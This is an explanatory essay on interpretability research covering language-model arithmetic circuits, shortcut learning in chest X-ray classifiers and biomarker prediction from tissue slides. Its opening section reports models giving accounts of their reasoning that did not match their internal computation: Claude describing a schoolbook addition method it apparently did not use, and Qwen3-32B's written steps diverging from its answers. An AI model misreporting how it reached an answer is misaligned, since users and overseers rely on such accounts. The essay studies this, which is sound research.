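When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the traced paths did not follow it. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to produce sums by predicting the answers. Nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the computation. One traced sum can't show how often self-reports are wrong, but it shows that a fluent and mathematically correct one may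 describe a method the model didn't use. Anyone relying on a model's account of its method therefore needs independent evidence that such accounts match its internal computation.

When a model writes out its steps before answering, it can read them back and use them, but whether it does so varies. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave Qwen3-32B (2025) a step-by-step rule for addition and asked it to record every step, with its optional reasoning mode switched off. It got 594 of 1,000 sums right, but only 28 of those answers matched the result of its recorded steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a string of zeros where the digits of the answer should have built up, and its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

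### Carries that probes can read

The carry is an obvious intermediate quantity to look for in the schoolbook method. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for it in Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025), whose developers have released checkpoints from successive stages of its training. Linear probes could read the carries into and out of each column about as well in an early checkpoint as in the final model.

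Dalton then tried to change the carries. Suppose the model is computing 247 + 135 = 382, where the units column carries 1 into the tens. The donor could be 242 + 135 = 377, which has no carry. If the intervention changes only the carry, the tens digit should drop from 8 to 7, giving 372, which matches neither original answer.

None of the three methods Dalton tried worked reliably. Pushing the activations along the direction found by the probe failed to control the carry. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap gave the predicted answer on 1.6% of 64 test pairs in the early checkpoint and 12.5% in the final model. Directly replacing the activations just before the column's calculation never gave the predicted answer.

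A probe may be able to read a quantity that the model doesn't use, as with the quotient in the digit-extraction networks. The input digits determine the carry, so a probe could find it even in a model that estimates the sum and looks up the last digit. But Dalton notes that the model might spread the carry over many places or store it in a form these methods can't isolate, so the failures don't show that it never uses a carry.

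The model may also get the carry from its written working, which it could look back at during the attempts at direct replacement. When Dalton blocked the final model's access to a statement that applied a carry, its answers changed no more than when he blocked a random statement. Blocking the preceding statement as well, which often gives the same carry, caused significantly more disruption than blocking a random pair. It also disturbed other digits, so the effect isn't specific to the carry, but it suggests that this model uses some of its written working.

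### The same sums in a new notation

Someone who understands addition can apply it to "forty-four plus twenty-two" as easily as to 44 + 22. If a model has learned separate rules for each notation, success in one may not carry over to another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama models from 2024 the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy sometimes depended heavily on the notation. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, got 21% of multiplications right when they were written as symbols and 73% when they were written as code.

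The most important late-layer neurons nevertheless overlapped across the three formats. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the shared neurons in those layers preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right answer in addition and subtraction, while removing them destroyed that preference quickly. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in every format.

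Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved when they were written as code or as a word problem but got wrong when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, whereas copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses one circuit for all three formats and that failures come from the state of that circuit. But the successful run had solved the same problem, so its late neurons already favoured the right answer, and copying their activations may simply have supplied that answer. The result shows that the last stage of the calculation works in much the same way across formats, but not that the earlier stages do, and the failed runs presumably went wrong in those earlier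 stages.

Spelling the numbers out is a harder test. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same additions and subtractions, written in digits and spelled out in three languages. For each model and format, they identified the 1% of units that most influenced the model's answers, then measured how many of these units the formats shared.

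| Format | Median accuracy | Approximate share of top units in common with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 13% |

Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their units. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more also tended to do better in English (r = 0.75), though the correlation was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. When an individual spelled-out problem hardly engaged a model's digit circuit, the model nearly always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but far from certain.

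So measuring a model's internals can help predict failures that accuracy on digits would miss. But in the model where de Varda and colleagues compared several predictors, the model's uncertainty about its next token explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the internal measurement did in English, and more in Spanish and Italian. They also point out that finding the same units engaged by two formats doesn't reveal which algorithm those units carry out. A shared bag of heuristics would produce overlap just as a shared general procedure would.

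Dalton's changes of notation bear more directly on the schoolbook method, which produces the units digit first. A model that used this method internally might be expected to do well when writing the answer from right to left. The final Olmo model was 57% accurate in that order, compared with 86% in the usual order. This is only modest evidence against the schoolbook method, because the two conditions used different sums and reversed answers are rare in training data.

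### Longer numbers

Barman and colleagues explain why longer numbers matter using "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever worked with numbers below 57 could have been using either operation. A language model's test results also cover only a finite set of sums, so Barman and colleagues recommend systematically extending the numbers while keeping the rule the same.

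Researchers trained small language models on sums up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. They also trained some versions in a way that encouraged their activations to represent numerical structure, and gave another version position labels that helped it line up the digits.

| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
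|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (2024), ordinary | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, extra number training | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025), ordinary | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra number training | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, position labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Probes on the Llama model suggest that better internal information about the sum isn't enough for the model to add longer numbers correctly. After ordinary training, a linear probe could identify the sum's last digit only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The extra number training raised this to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. The probes used only numbers up to 999, so they don't show whether the digit was still readable in the longer sums the model got wrong.

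A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself rule out a general procedure, because someone following one will still make occasional slips. If each digit adds the same independent chance of error, a method that gets 90% of five-digit sums right should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. With the step-by-step rule in its prompt, Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%, which is not far from that prediction, although its recorded steps make it doubtful that it was following the rule. By contrast, at the error rate Llama 3.2 1B showed within its training lengths, it should have got roughly 90% of the slightly longer sums right, but it got 0.1%.

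Such a sharp drop suggests that some part of the model's method stops working beyond the range of its training data, though that part may not be the arithmetic. The position labels contain no instructions for adding or carrying, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34%, so part of the ordinary model's problem was probably matching up the right digits. These are also very small models without calculators, so their scores are weak evidence of how well larger or newer systems add.

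Factors other than length also affect accuracy. In Dalton's tests, the Olmo checkpoints got 97–100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 66–74% when the digits looked likely to produce a long run of carries but didn't. Column addition doesn't obviously explain why the second kind would be harder. Familiarity may explain some of the gap, since one of the long-carry sums, 9999 + 1, was the only four-digit test sum that Dalton found in the model's public post-training data.

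### When heuristics make up an algorithm

A model can have both heuristics and a robust algorithm, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the two. The rule "the answer ends in 5" is a heuristic because it never identifies an answer by itself. Estimating the answer to within a span of ten and then choosing the number in that span with the right last digit is an algorithm, and it is correct whenever the estimate is good enough. It is more useful to distinguish methods that cover a fixed range of numbers from methods that can repeat their steps for as long as the input requires.

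A model could even combine the two, using column addition with three digits to a column and heuristics within each column. Llama 3 reads any whole number up to 999 as one token, and the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found apply to numbers of that size. To add 47,312 and 38,905, a model might use such heuristics to add 312 and 905, which gives 1,217. It would then keep 217 and carry the 1 to the sum of 47 and 38, which gives 86,217.

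Measuring accuracy on longer numbers would help to test this idea. If it is right, the model should fail gradually as the numbers get longer, and its mistakes should be limited to lost carries or errors within single groups, as long as it can keep the groups aligned. An intervention like Dalton's would be more direct. Removing the carry between the groups should change the answer to 85,217, whereas a model that estimates the whole sum at once would have no such carry to remove.

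## Chest X-ray models that detected the source of the image

Unlike addition, recognising pneumonia in a chest X-ray has no known intermediate steps that researchers could look for inside a model. They can still find out which parts or properties of an image change the model's answer, and whether those are related to the disease.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia detector's performance varied from one hospital to another. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) cites that work as evidence that networks can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Recognising the hospital helps a network predict a disease whenever the disease is more common at one hospital than at another.

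Studies of X-ray models usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen film with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a cue that is either present or absent,

AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2,

where p₁ is the share of diseased films with the cue and p₀ is the share of other films with it. Suppose a test pools 1,000 films from each of two hospitals, and 300 films from the first show pneumonia but only 20 from the second. The first hospital supplied 94% of the pneumonia films (300 of 320) and 42% of the rest (700 of 1,680). A model that recognises the hospital and nothing else therefore has an AUC of 0.76, although it is no better than chance within either hospital.

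### COVID-19 films from two collections

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined what such networks had learned. They trained their own networks in the same way on two datasets.

| | Films with COVID-19 | Films without COVID-19 |
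|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in publications and from websites | 112,120, from one hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I resembled the data used for the published detectors. All its positive films came from one collection and all its negative films from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In the formula above, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0, so a network that recognises only the source has an AUC of 1.

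The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out films from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to be safer to train on because its two collections came from the same region and one research team had published both. Networks trained on it also lost performance when tested on Dataset I. Dataset II's negative films came from a single hospital and its positive films from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

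DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the drop in performance at new hospitals. The first was that complex networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler models generalised no better. The second was that the task itself might have changed. Published films tend to show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive Spanish films may look normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

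Zhang and colleagues later found an even larger gap with COVIDx, a public collection that many developers used. They compared a network trained on COVIDx with one trained on films from Henry Ford Health, a Michigan hospital group. The positive and negative Henry Ford films came from the same hospitals and months.

| Training data | AUC on its own test films | AUC on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
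| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

Anyone choosing between the two networks by their own test scores would have picked the wrong one. Part of the reason is that positive and negative films in COVIDx differ in contrast and sharpness. Zhang and colleagues showed this with networks trained only to recognise altered contrast or sharpness in normal films. Although these networks were never trained to detect COVID-19, they separated COVIDx's positive films from its negative ones with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.84.

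### Which features changed the answer

DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the letters technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use these other features to assess COVID-19.

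The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, to make negative films resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which matches the real signs of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. Together, these changes reliably led the COVID-19 detectors to assign the films to the new class, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the changes to the lungs from that of the changes to the markers.

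DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, much as in activation patching. The marker style common in positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Both effects were significantly larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the odds, which is consistent with patients being positioned differently in different image collections. These edits show that the networks used the markers and the position of the body, but not how much of their performance came from either.

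### Why a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut

External validation means testing a model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. It can expose a model's reliance on a cue that stops working at the new institution, such as a local style of marker. DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss reliance on a cue that works in both places. They found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body in both datasets. The difference in positioning between positive and negative films also carried over from one dataset to the other.

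Suppose that men make up 60% of COVID-19 patients and 45% of other patients at each of two hospitals. A model that predicts COVID-19 from sex alone would have an AUC of 0.575 at both, so its performance would not drop from one hospital to the other. The COVIDx network's external AUCs were 0.57–0.61, low enough that a cue like this could account for much of its performance.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared at the new hospitals and that shortcuts that also worked there probably supplied some of the rest. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much those shortcuts contributed, so the genuine share remains an estimate.

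A model can also score badly at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on films from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on films from Stanford. It detected 42% of patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford films with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. The cut-off chosen at the first hospital was wrong for the second, which is much easier to fix than a shortcut. On films from two hospitals in Hanoi, the network's average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, probably because five radiologists had agreed on those labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

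### Hiding the lungs

Masking tests a model by covering part of the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied it to 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Valencia collection that DeGrave and colleagues also used. They made five versions of the X-rays: complete, without the lungs, without a rectangle enclosing the lungs, with only the lungs, and with only the rectangle. Blacking out the rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out. They trained separate networks on each version and tested every network on all five.

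Networks trained and tested on films with the whole rectangle removed, leaving only the margins, could still detect all five conditions in the study, with a lowest AUC of 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the margins contain more information about the label than those three facts.

As with linear probes, the original network may not use the information that a new network can extract from the margins, so testing the networks trained on complete films is more informative. These networks did better on every condition with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, their AUCs for pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) were near or below chance.

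Some of this is expected. A sound model should use areas outside the lungs to detect an enlarged heart, which lies between them, or an effusion, which collects around them. This argument is weaker for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lung itself. As Sourget and colleagues enlarged the black area over the lungs, the networks' AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until they had covered the entire image.

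The poor results with only the lungs visible are weaker evidence because the networks had never seen lungs on a black background during training, and an unfamiliar image can disrupt a network whatever it normally relies on. Covering an equally large irrelevant area helps to separate this disruption from the effect of removing information the network uses. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit with this kind of control. Contrast and sharpness are also a problem because they affect the whole film, so a model that relies on them could do well whether the lungs are hidden or shown.

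Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, partly by comparing the size of the disc with that of the hollow at its centre. For networks trained and tested on the same version of the images, the results were:

| Visible part | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
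| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle enclosing the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

These networks needed the disc, as a sound model would. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one class of images, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma, the smallest enlargement was enough to bring the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0. The network apparently treats size as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone doesn't indicate the disease. The masking scores could not reveal this, because the cue lies inside the area assumed to be relevant. But the enlargement also exposed a strip of tissue that was absent from the network's training images, so the network may have reacted partly to that.

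### Adding a disease to a normal film

Counterfactual editing changes one feature of an image, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and compares the model's answers before and after. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editing tool by combining RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from written descriptions, with software that alters existing images. They started with X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal and made six versions of each, each with one added condition: an enlarged heart, oedema, effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass.

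If a model recognises each condition by its own signs, adding a lung mass to an X-ray should raise the model's score for a lung mass and leave its other scores roughly unchanged. Cooke and colleagues tested four existing models, and none behaved this way. In Ark+, a large model trained on many collections of X-rays, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points, even though Ark+ showed the least shortcut learning of the four overall. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use the presence of one disease as a sign of others.

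The conclusion depends on how realistic the edits are and how reliably they add only the requested condition. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic and found the requested condition in 89–99% of cases, depending on which of the six conditions it was. But an enlarged heart also appeared without being requested in 35–50% of the films edited to add most other conditions, and in 92% of those edited to add oedema. A model that gave these films a higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been right, though a higher score for a hernia after oedema was added is harder to justify.

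Editing can also leave traces that no reader notices, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues' contrast-detecting network almost perfectly separated real normal films from normal films generated by RoentGen. Edited films start from real ones, so the difference may be smaller, but the traces could still affect the results. Two of the four models tended to report oedema whatever condition the researchers had added, as one would expect if the models were reacting to the editing itself. Running normal films through the same software with a request for a normal chest would help test this.

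A model that responds to one disease by raising its score for another is not necessarily making a mistake. Sick patients often have several conditions at once, so this can improve the average performance of a model that estimates probabilities. It becomes a problem when a doctor takes the higher score to mean that the second disease is visible on the film.

Training on edited films gives some support to Cooke and colleagues' interpretation. When they added such films to the training data of a new model, its AUC improved by 3–19% in internal tests and, for five of the six conditions, by 1–11% in external tests. But the new model tended to underestimate a second condition when one was already present, because each edited film contained only one added condition. All these tests add disease to normal films. Removing the visible signs of pneumonia and checking whether a model still reports it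 would be a more direct test for a shortcut such as a marker.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Heatmaps need no editing, and a hospital can display one beside every prediction. In the main network that Chapagai and colleagues studied, the last layers divide a film into a 10 × 10 grid and compute 1,024 features for each square. For a given disease, each square's contribution M is a weighted sum of its features, and the disease score is

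score = b + average of M over the 100 squares,

where b is a constant. Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, shows M for each square, with negative values set to zero. It is therefore a breakdown of the score by location. It shows where the evidence came from, but the 1,024 features, which hold the information about what the network detected there, have disappeared into one number per square.

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by how well they overlap with areas that radiologists have marked. In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four vision-language models this way. These models take an image and text and answer in text. According to the Russian press report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, the team also compared the models' maps with simple templates that show where each finding appears on average, regardless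 of the film in question. On typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than the templates. The maps of two models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, followed the location of the disease on the film, but only on unusual cases.

Without such a baseline, high overlap can be misleading. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, the peak of the heatmap fell inside the marked area for 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. The heart is in much the same place on every film, so a fixed map would also do well on enlarged hearts.

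The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that the models in the Hyderabad audit located findings less well when the researchers removed the diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that a model may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map. If so, a well-placed map would reflect where the disease usually occurs and would not be evidence of how the model reached the diagnosis. The two radiologists in the study preferred MedGemma's maps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked areas. The researchers think a broader map may help doctors judge the extent of a disease.

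*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a less favourable result for MedGemma. On 637 PadChest cases, the boxes marking the true finding received 3.7% of the model's attention, compared with 4.2–5.2% for shifted or randomly placed boxes. Other methods of extracting a map from vision-language models put the peak inside the marked area in up to about half of cases, so a poor result may be due to the type of map as well as the model.

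### Whether a heatmap describes the model

A heatmap can overlap with the diseased area and still be a poor description of the network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check, replacing a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether its heatmaps change. Some types of heatmap barely changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Chapagai and colleagues applied the check to their two networks. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation between the new maps and the old ones was 0.03 in one network and −0.13 in the other, so both passed, which shows only that the maps depend on the trained weights.

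Covering one part of an X-ray at a time and measuring the change in the model's score shows more directly which areas affect the prediction. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) used this method to evaluate PACE, a technique for locating findings. At loose overlap thresholds, PACE's maps matched radiologists' boxes better than ordinary heatmaps did. But they matched the areas that affected the prediction less well in all three network designs tested. A map that looks more like a radiologist's markings can therefore be a worse description of how the model makes its predictions.

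Hospitals might still find heatmaps useful if badly placed ones warned of wrong answers. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of each map's heat that fell within the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6. The median for their main network was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false alarms. They then compared this ratio with the network's confidence (how far its score was above the cut-off) as a way to tell correct alarms from false ones.

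| Films from | AUC using the heatmap | AUC using the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heatmap helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and even there it was less informative than the network's confidence. Combining the two in a formula fitted to NIH data made error detection slightly worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated heatmaps had gone with slightly more errors at the NIH. The measure is crude because it counts heat on the wrong lung as much as heat on the correct one. A measure that compared the heatmap with the expected site of each disease might do better.

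A heatmap can highlight the right place without showing which feature the model used there. *Mask of Truth* cites two studies in which chest drains affected how models classified pneumothorax, or air around the lung. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so they often lie close to the trapped air, and a heatmap centred there could come from a model that detects the air or from one that detects the drain. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in scans of the brain, breast and liver. It selected cases where a model answered wrongly from a scan without a contrast agent but correctly from one with it. The model's attention was distributed similarly over both scans, so it must have extracted different information from those places. For pneumothorax, measuring performance separately on X-rays with and without a drain (stratified evaluation) would show how much the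 model depends on the drain.

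## Cancer biomarkers predicted from tissue slides

In pathology, the suspect cue is often a real property of the tumour, so a model that relies on it is harder to judge than one that relies on a side marker or a chest drain, neither of which is a sign of disease. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) used stratified evaluation to test models that predict a tumour's molecular properties from tissue images. They concluded that the models pick up mixtures of properties that tend to occur together.

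### Why predict a biomarker from a slide

A molecular biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour's genes or proteins that helps doctors predict the course of the disease or choose a treatment. For example, breast tumours that make too much of the protein HER2 can respond to drugs that target it. Laboratories measure biomarkers by sequencing DNA or RNA, or by staining tissue for one protein. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, these tests are slow and expensive, many patients who could benefit never get them, and a biopsy may leave too little tissue for testing.

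Nearly every cancer patient already has a slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the two dyes that pathologists use for routine diagnosis. A model that predicted biomarkers from a scan of that slide would need no extra tissue. The British company Panakeia (2026) reports that its software can predict microsatellite instability (MSI) from such a scan in minutes. MSI is a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA that occurs when a tumour loses one of its DNA repair systems. In a test on 1,243 patients with colorectal cancer, the software gave a result for about 87% of cases and matched the laboratory result in 93.8%.

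### How MSI can stand in for a BRAF mutation

The gene BRAF helps control cell growth, and a mutation called V600E keeps its protein switched on. In colorectal cancer, this mutation is common in tumours with MSI and much rarer in the rest. Tumours with MSI also tend to look different under the microscope, often with many immune cells and pools of mucus. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore do well by detecting MSI, even if it has learned no sign of the mutation itself. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, Kim Branson, a co-author of the study from the drug company GSK, compares this to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas.

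Suppose a hospital has 1,000 colorectal tumours with this invented breakdown:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| No MSI | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A model that detects MSI perfectly and nothing else gives one high score to the 160 tumours in the first row and one low score to the other 840. 70% of the tumours with the mutation get the high score, as do 10% of those without it. The formula for a cue that is either present or absent gives an AUC of ½ + (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.80.

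Within either row, every tumour has the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. The overall AUC comes entirely from comparisons between the rows. Pairing each tumour that has the mutation with each one that doesn't gives 90,000 pairs. The model ranks 63% of these correctly, and all of those consist of a mutated tumour with MSI and an unmutated one without MSI. It ranks 3% incorrectly and gives both tumours the same score in the rest.

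Plain accuracy would be even less informative here. If the model predicts "mutated" whenever it detects MSI, it is right on 88% of the tumours, but a model that always predicts "not mutated" is right on 90%.

### Performance within subgroups

Dawood and colleagues analysed data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured which biomarkers occur together, or exclude each other, more often than by chance. They then trained several kinds of model and calculated the AUC within each group of patients who shared another biomarker, a tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks) or a similar number of mutations. They also used permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle labels at random to show how large a difference could arise by chance.

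For colorectal cancer, they found that performance fell substantially both when they predicted BRAF mutations within groups of the same MSI status and when they predicted MSI within groups of the same BRAF status. They gave some figures for other cancers in their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. TP53 is a gene often mutated in cancer, and the oestrogen receptor is a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. TCGA (The Cancer Genome Atlas) and CPTAC are two public collections of tumour data.

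| Biomarker and tumours | AUC, all grades | AUC within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, endometrial, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
| TP53, breast, TCGA | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast, White patients in TCGA | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

The models in the table use features from TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. Dawood and colleagues added these models after a reviewer asked whether the problem was limited to their chosen methods. Another reviewer suggested training on the links between biomarkers directly. A model that predicted several biomarkers at once scored higher on the endometrial tumours in CPTAC, with an AUC of 0.74, but its AUC fell to 0.60 on the high-grade ones. The analysis of White patients addressed a third concern, that differences between populations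 might explain the falls. It makes race an unlikely explanation but does not rule out other differences between patients.

Some of the falls may have other causes. For the breast cancer figures, the researchers trained a new model within each grade, so each had fewer examples than the model trained on all grades. Strata can also be very small. *Dictionary-based Pathology Mining with Hard-instance-assisted Classifier Debiasing for Genetic Biomarker Prediction* (2026) lists only 62 slides with MSI and 53 with a BRAF mutation in TCGA's colorectal collection. If half of the 62 MSI slides had a BRAF mutation, an AUC of 0.70 among them would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83.

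Even an excellent model's AUC should fall when it is measured within groups of tumours that have the same MSI status. The best estimate of whether a tumour has a BRAF mutation would use every available clue, including MSI, but MSI cannot help distinguish tumours that share the same status. The size of the fall therefore shows how much the overall AUC depended on MSI and features correlated with it. The AUC within the groups is a better measure of what else the model has detected, which could be the mutation's own effects or another correlated feature that nobody has held constant.

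The links between biomarkers can differ from one collection to another, which complicates external testing. Dawood and colleagues found that external AUCs could rise as well as fall with the strength of these links, so a good external result doesn't prove that a model has learned the biomarker. One TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in TCGA and 0.36, worse than guessing, on those in CPTAC. They attribute the drop to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because all the tumours in this comparison are high grade, and the frequency of mutations among them doesn't affect how the model ranks one against another. The model may depend on finer features whose link with TP53 differs between the collections, or the CPTAC group may be too small for a reliable figure.

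### Tumour grade as a baseline

Predictions from information that doctors already have, such as tumour grade, provide a simple clinical baseline for the models. For certain tasks, according to the University of Warwick, the models scored just over 80% and tumour grade alone scored about 75%. The university calls these accuracy scores, but the study measured AUC, on which guessing scores 50%. If the figures are AUCs, the models beat guessing by about 30 points and grade alone beats it by about 25.

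This makes the models less impressive, but it doesn't show that they use grade. A model could reach 80% by estimating the grade and adding a little other information, or by using entirely different features that are about as informative. In the first case, combining the model's score with the pathologist's grade should predict the biomarker little better than the model does alone. In the second, the combination should do much better than either alone. Branson proposes that a model should have to provide information beyond the grade, and comparing the combined prediction with grade alone would test that directly.

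### When using a correlated feature is a fault

MSI is as much a part of the tumour's biology as the BRAF mutation, and doctors often infer one thing from another that usually accompanies it. Whether a model is wrong to do the same depends partly on whether the correlation holds in the patients it will be used on. People with Lynch syndrome inherit a fault in DNA repair, and their colorectal tumours usually have MSI but rarely a BRAF mutation. Suppose a clinic specialising in the syndrome also has 160 tumours with MSI, but only 10 of them have the mutation, and its other 840 tumours are the same as in the table. The model that detects only MSI would still do so perfectly, but its AUC for the BRAF mutation would be 0.55, and only 6% of the tumours it flags would have the mutation, down from 44%.

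Where the correlation holds, a laboratory that can't sequence every tumour straight away might start with the 160 that the model flags. It would find 70 of the 100 mutations with 16% of the tests, and would do no harm as long as it tested the other tumours in time. Detecting only MSI makes little difference for this purpose, except that a laboratory with MSI results could draw up the same list without a model.

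Choosing a drug, however, requires knowing which markers a tumour has. Dawood and colleagues point out that MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy drugs such as pembrolizumab, whereas doctors treat tumours with the BRAF mutation using drugs that block BRAF and related growth signals. Anyone who assumed that the model had detected BRAF mutations would be wrong about 90 of the 160 flagged tumours and would miss 30 others that have the mutation.

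Even a careful doctor could count the same evidence twice. Suppose a laboratory test has found MSI, which puts the chance of a BRAF mutation at 44% in the first hospital, and the model then flags the tumour. The flag is seven times as common among tumours with the mutation as among those without it, so a doctor who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by seven and estimates the chance at 84%. The true chance is still 44%, because the model has only detected MSI again. A hospital can prevent this mistake by reporting the model's performance within each MSI group, which shows that the flag adds no information once MSI status is known.

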